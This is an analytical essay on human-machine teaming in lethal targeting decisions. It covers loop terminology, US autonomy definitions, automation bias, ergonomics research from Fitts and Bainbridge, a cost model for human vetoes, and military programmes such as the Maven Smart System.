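# Human-machine teaming in decisions to kill: the case for keeping a human in the loop, and where it is contested

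## Who decides what when a weapon uses AI

Human-machine teaming divides a task between people and automated systems so that both contribute to one decision or action. In armed forces, the task is increasingly an attack. Software searches drone video, radar returns or intercepted calls for possible targets, and officers decide whether to strike them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June 2026, reports that militaries are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into decisions about which targets to choose, what kind of force to use and how much, and how much weight to give likely civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch campaigns for human control over such decisions, but others also report the trend. In the same month, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options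 ‘within seconds’*, described one such tool and continuing concern about who governs it.

Many soldiers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists believe that a person and a machine make better decisions together than either does alone, and that a person should approve any use of lethal force. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the person does, which varies by weapon and by stage of the attack.

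### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle consists of finding a possible target, identifying and approving it, striking it, and assessing the result. In a hypothetical army brigade's strike cell, software takes in drone video and intercepted phone and radio signals and proposes targets, scoring each from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches known enemy units. An analyst reviews the proposals and drops the bad ones. A commander approves or refuses each remaining target, and a drone crew carries out the approved strikes.

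The cycle starts with a search. Human analysts used to do this by watching video and reading transcripts, but modern sensors now collect more than any staff can review. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, describes commercial products that make the first pass. Palantir, an American data company, says its MetaConstellation platform combines satellite, radar and acoustic data and notifies staff when the data match a rule they have written. Another firm, Primer, sells software that scans intercepted Russian speech for places, people and weapons, then translates and summarises it. Nobody has decided to kill anyone at this stage, but a person may never see what the software passes over.

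Somebody then has to establish what the thing is. Four men around a truck may be a mortar team or a family moving house. In the cell, the software supplies a first answer, the score, and the analyst checks it against the video, other intelligence and a map of schools and clinics. This step matters more to the decision to kill than its clerical appearance suggests, because a commander who approves a strike on "a mortar team" relies on an earlier finding that it is one. American planners have long recognized its importance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had a 230-page manual on target development, and *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights its warning that carelessness in this work could, in extreme cases, damage the strategic position of the United States and its allies.

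At the approval step, the commander asks whether the target is lawful, which weapon to use, what harm to civilians to expect, and whether the military gain justifies that harm. Software can generate and rank the options. The commander makes the formal decision to kill at this step, and the cell does not strike without it.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts three to six people for a strike by a single small attack drone in the war in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive charge, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Software can take over part of the pilot's work, especially the final approach, when jamming is most likely to cut the radio link. A person can call off the attack until the link breaks, after which the earlier approval has to cover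 whatever the drone does next.

The last step is assessment, in which staff, or software comparing images, work out what the weapon hit and whether to attack again. Mistakes here carry over into the next cycle. If the cell records a destroyed farm truck as a destroyed mortar, the analyst has one more reason to trust the software's scores.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate these weapons usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system uses force by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without a person authorising or supervising each attack.

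American policy sorts weapons differently, by who selects the target. Its categories come from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same but lets an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from the American law and policy forum Just Security, pairs the first two loop terms with their nearest official categories. The third pairing below follows from the definitions.

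| Position of the person | What it would mean for the strike cell | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Nothing fires until the commander authorises the strike | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The software picks targets and fires; the commander watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The software picks targets and fires; nobody authorises or supervises the engagement | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

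American definitions count an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, so an official who promises that a human will supervise a system may still be describing an autonomous weapon. Even when humans are "out of the loop," someone has chosen to launch the weapon and decided where and for how long it will search. Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters, arguably belongs in this category. Its operator decides to attack a type of target within an area, and its sensors determine which particular object it strikes.

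The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is also unclear, because an operator may select a group of targets and leave the rest to the weapon. The Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one, because the operator did, in a sense, select those tanks, but nobody has looked at the vehicles the drones are about to hit.

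It is also impossible to tell from the hardware alone which category a weapon falls into. The American manufacturer Anduril has advertised its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts that person in the loop. The same drone could operate in either mode if its owner changed the settings and orders. Outsiders therefore struggle to establish afterwards what happened. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

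"In the loop" has more than one official meaning. Bloomberg journalists reviewed an unpublished American targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. According to their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the manual describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. In the strike cell, the software initiates the action by proposing a target, but the commander still holds the authority to fire. That commander is plainly in the loop on the definition above, but it is debatable whether the manual's description fits. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical.

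A person's position in the loop is a poor guide to the quality of their decision, so many governments and campaigners prefer a different standard, meaningful human control, which requires that people retain enough understanding, time and authority to govern a use of force. Suppose the strike cell's commander has eight seconds for each proposal and sees only the score, never the video. That commander is in the loop, since nothing fires without the commander's approval, but lacks the understanding and time that meaningful human control requires. How much of each is enough remains in dispute. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. The United States instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not interpret as requiring a person to approve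 every engagement.

### Software that only recommends

The software in the strike cell, as first described, is a decision-support system. It gathers, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person, so the cell stops without its commander. The cell contains no autonomous weapon, which would keep operating without the commander once activated.

The difference matters in law and policy because the Department of Defense's directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only produces a list of targets can fall outside the rules that govern the missile. A CSIS paper objects to this boundary, arguing that the choice of what to strike is moving from the drone to software that commands many drones, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include that software. Its proposed definition would cover any agent, in a munition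 or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would not cover the strike cell's software as it stands, but it would if someone connected the software directly to the drones and removed the approval step. Elsewhere, the same paper favours a wider scope that includes any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Under that wording, human approval would no longer be enough to keep the software outside the directive.

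There is a case for the wider reading, because a recommendation can shape an attack as strongly as pulling the trigger does. Suppose 400 vehicles cross the cell's sector in one day. The software proposes 20 of them as targets. The analyst passes 15 of those to the commander, who approves 12. People make every formal decision and refuse eight strikes, but they choose only among the 20 vehicles that the software selected. No officer considers the other 380, including any that carry a real mortar.

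The way software presents a target adds to the effect. Wood and colleagues cite research on framing, which found that people choose differently when the same options are worded or arranged differently. A red box around a truck or a score of 0.94 can therefore influence the officer's decision. The researchers also distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Both can make the same error about the same truck, but a nomination encourages the officer to leave the gravest part of the job, judging who may die, to the software. Israel's Lavender database, which scores people by the likelihood that they pose a threat, is their best-known example. They think autonomous weapons raise this worry less, and that the main question about the simpler ones is whether they work reliably. This contradicts the common assumption that human approval is enough to make a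 system less troubling. Their argument rests on general findings about human judgment, not measurements of officers at work, so it shows how approval could become empty but not how often it does.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

An approver can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's recommendation, or on its lack of a warning, when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the strike cell's software proposes a truck as a target with a score of 0.94, because a phone on board once belonged to an enemy mortar crew and the video shows men unloading long tubes. Footage from a second drone, open on the analyst's other screen, shows the same men laying the tubes in a ditch as irrigation pipe. The analyst sees the score and passes the target on. It would also be automation bias if the software normally flagged children near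 a target but failed to do so this time, and the analyst took the missing flag as proof that there were none, even though two were visible at the farm gate.

The words "available evidence" limit the term to mistakes that the person had the evidence to avoid. If the second drone had never flown, the analyst would have made the same fatal mistake, but not because of bias. Greater alertness would not have prevented it, though a better sensor might have.

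The next morning the analyst, who now knows about the irrigation pipe, receives another proposal with a similar score. This time the target really is a mortar team, and the video supports that, but the analyst rejects the proposal. That evening the team shells a village. Rejecting a machine's advice when it is right is called algorithm aversion. It is harder to notice than automation bias because a strike that never happened leaves no wreckage to investigate, and nobody may ever connect the shelling with the rejected proposal.

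The two errors make it hard to judge a review from its statistics. An analyst who rejects a quarter of all proposals may be catching the software's mistakes or rejecting correct proposals, and it is impossible to tell which from the rejection rate alone. If a commander orders the analyst to be more suspicious, the analyst may well accept fewer wrong proposals but reject more correct ones.

### The claims in dispute

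Supporters of the human approver make three claims. The ergonomic claim is that a person and a machine together perform better than either alone. The military claim is that armed forces need such teams to fight effectively. The ethical claim is that morality requires a person to make the decision to kill, even where a machine would choose as accurately.

Some critics reply that human approval at the moment of firing is the wrong safeguard, because the most important choices come earlier, when people design, test and deploy the system. Others argue that this approval is often nominal. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a lieutenant colonel, similarly fears that operators increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

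## The ergonomic case for combining people and machines

Ergonomics, or human factors, is the study of fitting equipment and tasks to the people who use them. Its practical case for teaming is that people and machines are good at different things and make different mistakes, so a pair that shares the work sensibly should do better than either alone. Armed forces have taken up the idea. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) describe the hope that teams will combine the best of soldiers and machines. They also call current AI brittle, meaning that it can fail in surprising ways or be deceived by an enemy, and count this among the reasons people remain in or on the loop.

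### Fitts's list

The argument is much older than military AI. American air-traffic planners wanted to know which jobs to give to controllers and which to equipment. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine fellow psychologists answered with a list of six things that people did better and five that the machines of the day did better.

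| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
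| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

If the strike cell followed Fitts's list, the software would watch the long hours of video and the analyst would judge the odd cases, such as a truck full of long tubes in a valley where farmers are repairing their ditches. Some abilities on the human side of the list, such as pattern recognition and induction, are no longer distinctively human. Fitts and his colleagues allowed for this when they warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. The cell uses software because it recognises patterns in video, and modern AI performs a kind of induction when it learns from masses of examples. The case for the analyst now rests more on judgment, improvisation and the recall of experience that the software's training did not include.

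The psychologists also concluded that people were poor monitors, which fits poorly with the usual picture of an officer supervising a weapon. Someone with little to do for long periods grows bored and inattentive, and sometimes falls asleep. They therefore proposed giving people active, interesting tasks and having machines monitor the people. On railways, people already kept the traffic moving while automatic equipment guarded against collisions. In a strike cell run on the same principle, the analyst would choose the targets and the software would block any strike on a clinic marked on the map. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, noted in its foreword that readers might question this view of human monitors and that experiments could settle the matter.

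### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function to either people or machines, but in most real systems they share functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a finer scheme that divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

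The levels come from an older ten-step scale. On the lowest step, the computer gives no help. On the fifth, it suggests one course of action and carries it out if the person approves. On the sixth, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. On the tenth, it decides and acts while ignoring the person. Moving from the fifth step to the sixth changes the person's role from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because silence then counts as consent rather than refusal.

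| Stage | What the strike cell's software does | What people do | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Takes in drone video and intercepted signals | Decide where to send the drones | High |
| Analysing it | Compares what it finds with known enemy units and gives a score | Check the score against other intelligence | High |
| Deciding | Proposes targets | Drop bad proposals; approve or refuse the rest | Middle |
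| Acting | Nothing, unless the drone steers its own final approach | Fly the strike | Low |

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only the lower half of this table. A second cell might have analysts who watch all the video themselves and a commander who also approves every strike. Both cells would have a human in the loop, but in the first, software selects what the humans see. The table also helps to locate the line that Wood and colleagues drew between processing intelligence and nominating targets. Software that transcribes a phone call is part of the analysis stage, while software that recommends striking a particular truck is part of the decision.

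A designer choosing a level of automation is supposed to ask how it will affect the people who work with it. The scheme's main criteria are mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, followed by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Parasuraman and colleagues justified this emphasis by pointing out that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. For example, an analyst who no longer has to watch video because software does it now has to judge the software's work.

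### Losing track of the situation

Fitts and his colleagues had seen the difficulty with that new job when they argued that an air-traffic controller cannot make an intelligent decision in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. This kind of understanding is called situation awareness, and its best-known definition comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. It has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

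At the farm, perception is seeing a truck, four men and some long tubes. Comprehension is realising that the men are laying irrigation pipe. Projection is expecting them to work their way along the ditch towards the house, so that a weapon arriving in two minutes would land near whoever is in the yard. A commander can reach the first level without the other two. For example, a still picture with a box around the truck shows the men and the tubes, but not the half-hour of digging that would have explained them.

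People tend to lose this awareness when they watch a machine do a job instead of doing it themselves. They notice failures late and take over badly because they first have to work out what is going on. Human-factors specialists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The term is easily confused with having a human out of the loop, which concerns authority over the weapon. The commander of the strike cell has that authority but can still have the out-of-the-loop problem if the software did all the looking.

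### Bainbridge's ironies

A sharp objection to putting a person in charge of automation came from within ergonomics. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can worsen the problems with human operators that it is meant to remove. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including those too difficult for the designers to specify. They also have to step in when the automation fails, which takes more skill than normal operation because something unusual has gone wrong.

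Meanwhile, operators' physical skills deteriorate without practice, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge added that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback on the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

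The strike cell could lose its skills in the same way. An analyst who watched raw video for five years before the software arrived has seen thousands of ordinary trucks, but a successor who has only reviewed the software's proposals has seen mostly trucks it flagged as suspicious. The successor therefore has little sense of how often farmers carry long tubes. The cell also gets poor feedback, because it seldom learns which of its refusals were mistakes.

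Bainbridge's other arguments concern monitoring. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Asking operators to write down readings did not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Her most serious irony was that a plant installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then gives the operator what she called "an impossible task", checking the computer's decisions. The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear on what basis the operator would do even that.

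Not all of these findings carry over to targeting. The finding on vigilance concerns people who wait for rare events, so it applies strongly to a commander on the loop who watches a weapon that is nearly always right. It applies less to an analyst who has to accept or refuse 20 proposals a day, because each proposal requires an action. The loss of skill applies to both, as does the problem of checking a superior decision-maker, though how serious that problem is depends on whether the person checking knows anything the machine does not.

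### The reply: automate the analysis more than the decision

Supporters of teaming accept much of Bainbridge's diagnosis and respond by dividing the work differently. They would automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily and the decision more lightly, and keep the person busy with the substance of the task. Parasuraman and colleagues leaned this way for decisions where a mistake could have serious consequences. In the cell, the software would still search the video and put the phone record, the second drone's footage and the map of schools side by side. The analyst would then work out what the truck was, instead of confirming or rejecting the software's answer. This follows the 1951 advice to give people active tasks and exercises the skill the analyst will need when the software fails.

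Some of the experiments that Bainbridge reviewed give mixed evidence on the reply. In one, computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlling a single simple process did better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator with many demands at once they did better with an autopilot. Bainbridge took the autopilot result to suggest that help is most useful when workload is high. A strike cell with 400 vehicles crossing its sector may well have such a workload. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, who examined how people supervise automation in networked warfare, listed information overload and the choice of a suitable level of automation among ten problems that could seriously affect operators there.

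That same volume of work makes the reply hard to carry out. Nobody can form an independent view of 400 vehicles, so the software has to leave some out, which is already part of the decision. A score also blurs the distinction between analysis and decision, because the scheme counts it as analysis but in practice it works as a recommendation. There is some doubt about the scheme itself, too. In an exchange with another human-factors researcher, David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from real life. The advice to automate analysis more than decision is therefore a reasonable starting point for a design, but the designer would still have to test the design with real operators under a realistic load.

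### When a human veto helps

Many systems will keep the simpler arrangement in which the machine proposes and a person may refuse. Whether the refusal is worth having depends on five quantities:

- p is the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong.
- c is the catch rate, the share of those wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects.
- f is the share of right proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake.
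- W is the cost of a wrong strike.
- M is the cost of missing a valid target.

Take one proposal at random. The chance that it is wrong and that the reviewer stops it is p × c, and stopping it saves W. The chance that it is right and that the reviewer stops it anyway is (1 − p) × f, and that costs M. Adding the reviewer therefore improves on the machine alone when

p × c × W > (1 − p) × f × M.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong (p = 0.1), and the analyst mistakenly rejects 5% of the 900 right ones (f = 0.05), missing 45 valid targets. If the analyst catches 60% of the wrong proposals, review prevents 60 wrong strikes and is worthwhile if W is above 0.75M. If the analyst catches only 10%, review prevents just 10 wrong strikes for the same 45 missed targets, so W must exceed 4.5M. The last row below shows what happens when the software improves and the analyst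 does not.

| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Catch rate | Wrong strikes left | Valid targets lost | Review pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 40 | 45 | W > 0.75M |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 45 | W > 4.5M |
| 10 | 0.6 | 4 | about 50 | W > 8.25M |

Better software makes the veto harder to justify, because the analyst has fewer errors to catch and more correct proposals to veto by mistake. But many people would consider killing a farming family far more than 8.25 times as bad as letting a mortar team escape, and they would favour review even in the case shown in the last row.

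When W is this high, the strikes can do more harm than good even if review improves on the machine. The inequality doesn't show this because it compares review only with the machine acting alone. Say that W is 20M, and count each valid target struck as a gain of M. Without review, the software's 900 good strikes gain 900M and its 100 wrong ones lose 2,000M, for a net loss of 1,100M. With the weak analyst, the cell makes 855 good strikes and 90 wrong ones, for a net loss of 945M. That is 155M better than without review, but the cell would do better still to stop striking. Only the analyst who catches 60% brings the total just above zero, to 55M. An official who can show that human review improves on the machine has therefore not yet shown that the reviewed strikes are acceptable.

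The calculation leaves out delay. If another 90 valid targets drove away while the better analyst was checking, the cell would lose 135 in all, and W would have to exceed 2.25M instead of 0.75M. The calculation also treats all wrong strikes as equally bad. An analyst who misses many wrong strikes on empty trucks but reliably spots schools is worth more than their catch rate indicates. Finally, a veto can't add a target that the software passed over.

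The inequality only shows which numbers to look for, and none of the numbers for c and f comes from a real cell. Experiments on automation bias measure how often operators notice a machine's errors, and a large meta-analysis compares human-AI combinations with the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

### Errors that coincide

The catch rate depends as much on what the reviewer can see as on how careful the reviewer is. At the farm, an analyst who has only the phone record and the first drone's video can be misled in the same way as the software, and going over them again will not reveal the irrigation ditch. The analyst and the software then tend to be wrong about the same trucks, so the second opinion adds little.

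In 90 of the 100 wrong proposals, the data themselves might be misleading. Those 90 would look like valid targets to the analyst, who would reject them at the same 5% rate as valid ones, removing four or five. In the other ten, the software misread good data, and the analyst, who catches 60% of errors that the data on the screen reveal, would catch six. The overall catch rate would be about 0.1, and W would have to exceed roughly 4.3M for review to be worthwhile. The analyst would be as diligent as before, but the cell would gain little more from the review than it would with the analyst who caught only one error in ten.

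This is not automation bias, because the analyst has no contrary evidence to overlook. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, presents six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed. Two of them are sufficient understanding of the situation and sufficient understanding of the system, including where the system's information came from and how good it is. Understanding the system can partly make up for a lack of understanding of the situation. An analyst who knows that phones change hands often in this district has reason to doubt the proposal even without seeing the ditch.

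The software and the analyst can make different errors even when they use the same data. A pattern painted on a roof might trigger an error in the software but look absurd to a person, and the analyst may recognise a type of farm trailer that was missing from the software's training examples. In such cases, the old argument for combining people and machines because their abilities differ still holds. When the data themselves are misleading, the analyst needs another source, such as the second drone or an observer who can see the ditch.

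## The military case for human-machine teams

The ergonomic argument for human-machine teams concerns the quality of a single decision. Armed forces also want these teams because they have to decide faster than an opponent who is trying to fool their sensors and jam their radios, and because they have to persuade soldiers to rely on the equipment they buy.

### From the Third Offset to current doctrine

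In September 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in London that a "third offset strategy" would rest on human-machine collaboration, according to Defense News' *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015). An offset strategy uses better technology and new ways of organising forces to make up for an opponent's strength, instead of matching the size of its forces. That December, Work (2015) described the two earlier offset strategies in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*. In the 1950s the United States offset the larger Soviet army with battlefield nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, the United States turned to precise conventional weapons. By 2015 Russia and China were building precise weapons of their own, and Work looked to artificial intelligence for the next advantage. He didn't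 expect the technology to give a lasting lead, because commercial firms were developing it and it would be available to everyone. But he thought the United States would start with an advantage in the people who used it.

Work used "collaboration" for machines that help a person decide, such as the F-35 pilot's helmet, which merges sensor data into one picture. The strike cell's software is another example. He used "combat teaming" for people who operate alongside unmanned vehicles, as Apache helicopter crews do with the Gray Eagle drone. Work believed that only humans should decide to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks too fast for people to respond to, such as incoming rockets. He presented the strategy as a hypothesis that war games and demonstrations would have to verify.

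Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, promoted the idea as "centaur warfighting", after a form of chess in which a person and a computer play on the same side. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), he claimed that such teams were the best in chess and would be the best in combat. The usual evidence is a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Both Work and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note meant to guide British forces until 2035, cited it.

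One tournament in a game with fixed rules, where both players see the whole board, is weak evidence about war. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion quoted in the British note, drew a narrower lesson from it. He concluded that the amateurs beat strong players who also had computers because the amateurs had a better process for using theirs. A footnote in the note mentions AlphaZero, a program that reached the highest level of chess after four hours of playing against itself. AlphaZero's success makes it less clear what a human partner would still contribute, even in chess.

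In the rest of its note, which relies less on chess, the British ministry warned, like Bainbridge, against automating whatever is possible and leaving people the remainder. It expected that approach to produce cheap forces that break easily. It wanted operators to change the level of automation during an operation, giving machines the low-risk tasks and keeping the ambiguous ones. It also limited its conclusions to narrow AI, software built for particular tasks, and accepted that they would no longer hold if machines could do nearly everything a human brain can.

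Militaries have since adopted the language of teaming and, in places, made the tools for it standard equipment. The British Army (2022) set out its approach to robotics under the heading "Generating Human-Machine Teams". In the United States, Work's strategy group led in 2017 to Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to bring AI into military operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces how the project produced the Maven Smart System, software that helps soldiers find and choose targets. In April 2026 the Pentagon was turning that software into a formal, established programme, according to CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

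The balance within the team may also be changing. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Britain's chief of defence staff, Knighton (2026), described planning in today's headquarters as people enabled by technology and said he wanted "technology enabled by people". This is closer to what Sparrow and Henschke (2023) predicted in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, where they argued against Scharre that AI would come to direct teams of humans in important kinds of fighting. The minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, stands for a team in which the nonhuman part does the thinking.

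### Why armed forces want both

The simplest reason not to rely on people alone is that there is too much data for them to process. Knighton said AI could process satellite images, electronic signals and battlefield reports on a scale no human headquarters could match. He gave the example of Ukraine, which moved and hid its air defences in the days before the 2022 invasion. He suggested that Russia might have found and destroyed them with the tools American forces now have. Nobody can test that claim, but it explains why commanders fear being the slower side.

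People also have trouble controlling many machines at once. The UK Ministry of Defence reported trials in 2016 in which operators coped with four or five unmanned systems, as long as none needed concentrated attention. In other trials, operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones when the swarm appeared to them as a single unit. All of this supports adding machines but gives no reason to keep people, and an armed force that cared only about volume might remove the people.

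One reason to keep people in the team is that enemies cheat. The ministry argued that software trained on known examples tends to fail when a situation is very different from them, whereas people improvise from familiar skills, and even a poor improvisation usually works better. Its example is a soldier fighting through a town who sees a child with a gun and has to judge whether the child is a combatant or has merely picked up the weapon. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, made a similar point in May 2026, when he said that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", an event that nobody foresaw, according to Breaking Defense's *'Have to be very careful'* (2026).

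A recent accident may illustrate the danger, though its cause is uncertain. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that the Latvian military discussed a more specific theory, that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. A pilot with a working video link and a map might have noticed that the target was in Latvia.

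But jamming can also cut that video link, so it is an argument both for human judgment and for weapons that can work without it. People also aren't always better than machines at handling surprise. The British ministry observed that an automated system lacks initiative when an enemy does something unexpected, but doesn't suffer the shock that can paralyse human decision-making.

Another reason to keep a person involved is that a genuine target can still be the wrong thing to hit. Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to choose how. Suppose the strike cell's software correctly identifies an ammunition truck on a bridge. The commander refuses the strike because the brigade needs the bridge tomorrow, or because ceasefire talks opened an hour ago. More accurate software would still propose the truck, so a person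 would still be needed to refuse the strike. Staff could program some of these limits in advance, but only those they anticipated. The British ministry concluded that judging risk in its context would remain a human responsibility.

People can also stop a failure that identical machines would repeat. If a drone's software misjudges a type of vehicle, a hundred drones running that software will all make the same mistake, whereas ten human crews would probably misjudge different vehicles. The UK Ministry of Defence raised a related concern that complex automated systems collapse when they fail, instead of getting gradually worse. It cited American experience with automated air defences as evidence that well-integrated human operators are critical in guarding against such errors.

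If a software update made the cell's drones mistake a common farm trailer for a rocket launcher, and 40 such trailers crossed the sector at even intervals in a day, the drones would hit all 40 unless someone intervened. If an officer examined the first wreck within three hours and grounded the fleet, they would hit about five. The catch rate would not include the 35 strikes prevented, because the officer caught no wrong proposals beforehand. If a swarm attacked all 40 trailers within ten minutes, however, the officer would prevent none of the strikes. Something like the first case has happened on exercise, according to Probasco, when soldiers using Maven noticed a drop in accuracy and switched off algorithms.

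Finally, soldiers don't use equipment that they don't trust. One told Probasco's team that AI for artillery didn't work, but experience with the system later changed such opinions. According to the British ministry, confidence in a machine comes from understanding how it works, being able to predict what it will do, seeing it succeed often, and knowing the conditions in which it succeeds. When each operator supervises many machines, a fall in reliability quickly destroys trust in the whole system, and operators who distrust it have more work to do.

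Allies have to be confident too, because their troops may be close to the target. NATO's principles for military AI, which The Cove quotes, require "clear human responsibility", so an ally can at least expect that some person will answer for a strike. Human approval could also create trust that a system has not earned. The ministry itself warned that software might filter information until only one choice looked rational, leaving the operator with "the illusion of a human made decision".

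### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence that teaming works in targeting comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The software gathers data from satellites and other sensors, highlights images for analysts to review, and passes proposed strikes up the chain of command for approval. Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and was widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

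| | 18th Airborne Corps | Iraq war cell |
|---|---|---|
| People | Roughly 20 | More than 2,000 |
| Setting | Exercises, from simulations to live fire at practice targets | War |
| Performance | Equal to the Iraq cell, with no figure given | The standard of comparison, with no figure given |
| Share of targets wrongly identified | Not given | Not given |
| Civilian harm | Not given | Not given |

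The comparison gives only numbers of people, 20 and 2,000, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Engineers from software companies worked beside the soldiers during exercises, and at least 21 companies contributed to the system. It is unclear whether the 20 include any of these engineers, or how many of the 2,000 did work that satellites and computer networks would have taken over by now without any AI. The exercises also used practice targets, which don't hide or send false signals and don't have families living next to them.

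Probasco set out to explain how the army built the system, and did not test how well it chose targets. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise in June 2023. CSET also ran a joint project with the corps, so it was a partner as well as an observer. The claim rests largely on the word of people who had built or used the software, though it may still be true.

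If the claim is right, it shows augmentation, meaning that people with a machine do better than people without one. Twenty people could hardly have done the work of 2,000 by hand. It does not show synergy, meaning that the combination does better than either alone. Showing that would require a third cell in which the software chose targets without human review, and the exercises had none. The result therefore supports giving officers software, but it provides no evidence on whether the officers' approval improves on the software's own choices.

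Army leaders also hope that the corps's firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The exercises did not show that people can decide well at that rate.

### Commanders and ministers in 2026

Maven is now used in real operations as well as exercises. The journalist Katrina Manson, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, says that every US combatant command uses it and that it has supported operations against Iran. As such systems have spread, senior figures have disagreed publicly about how far their use should go.

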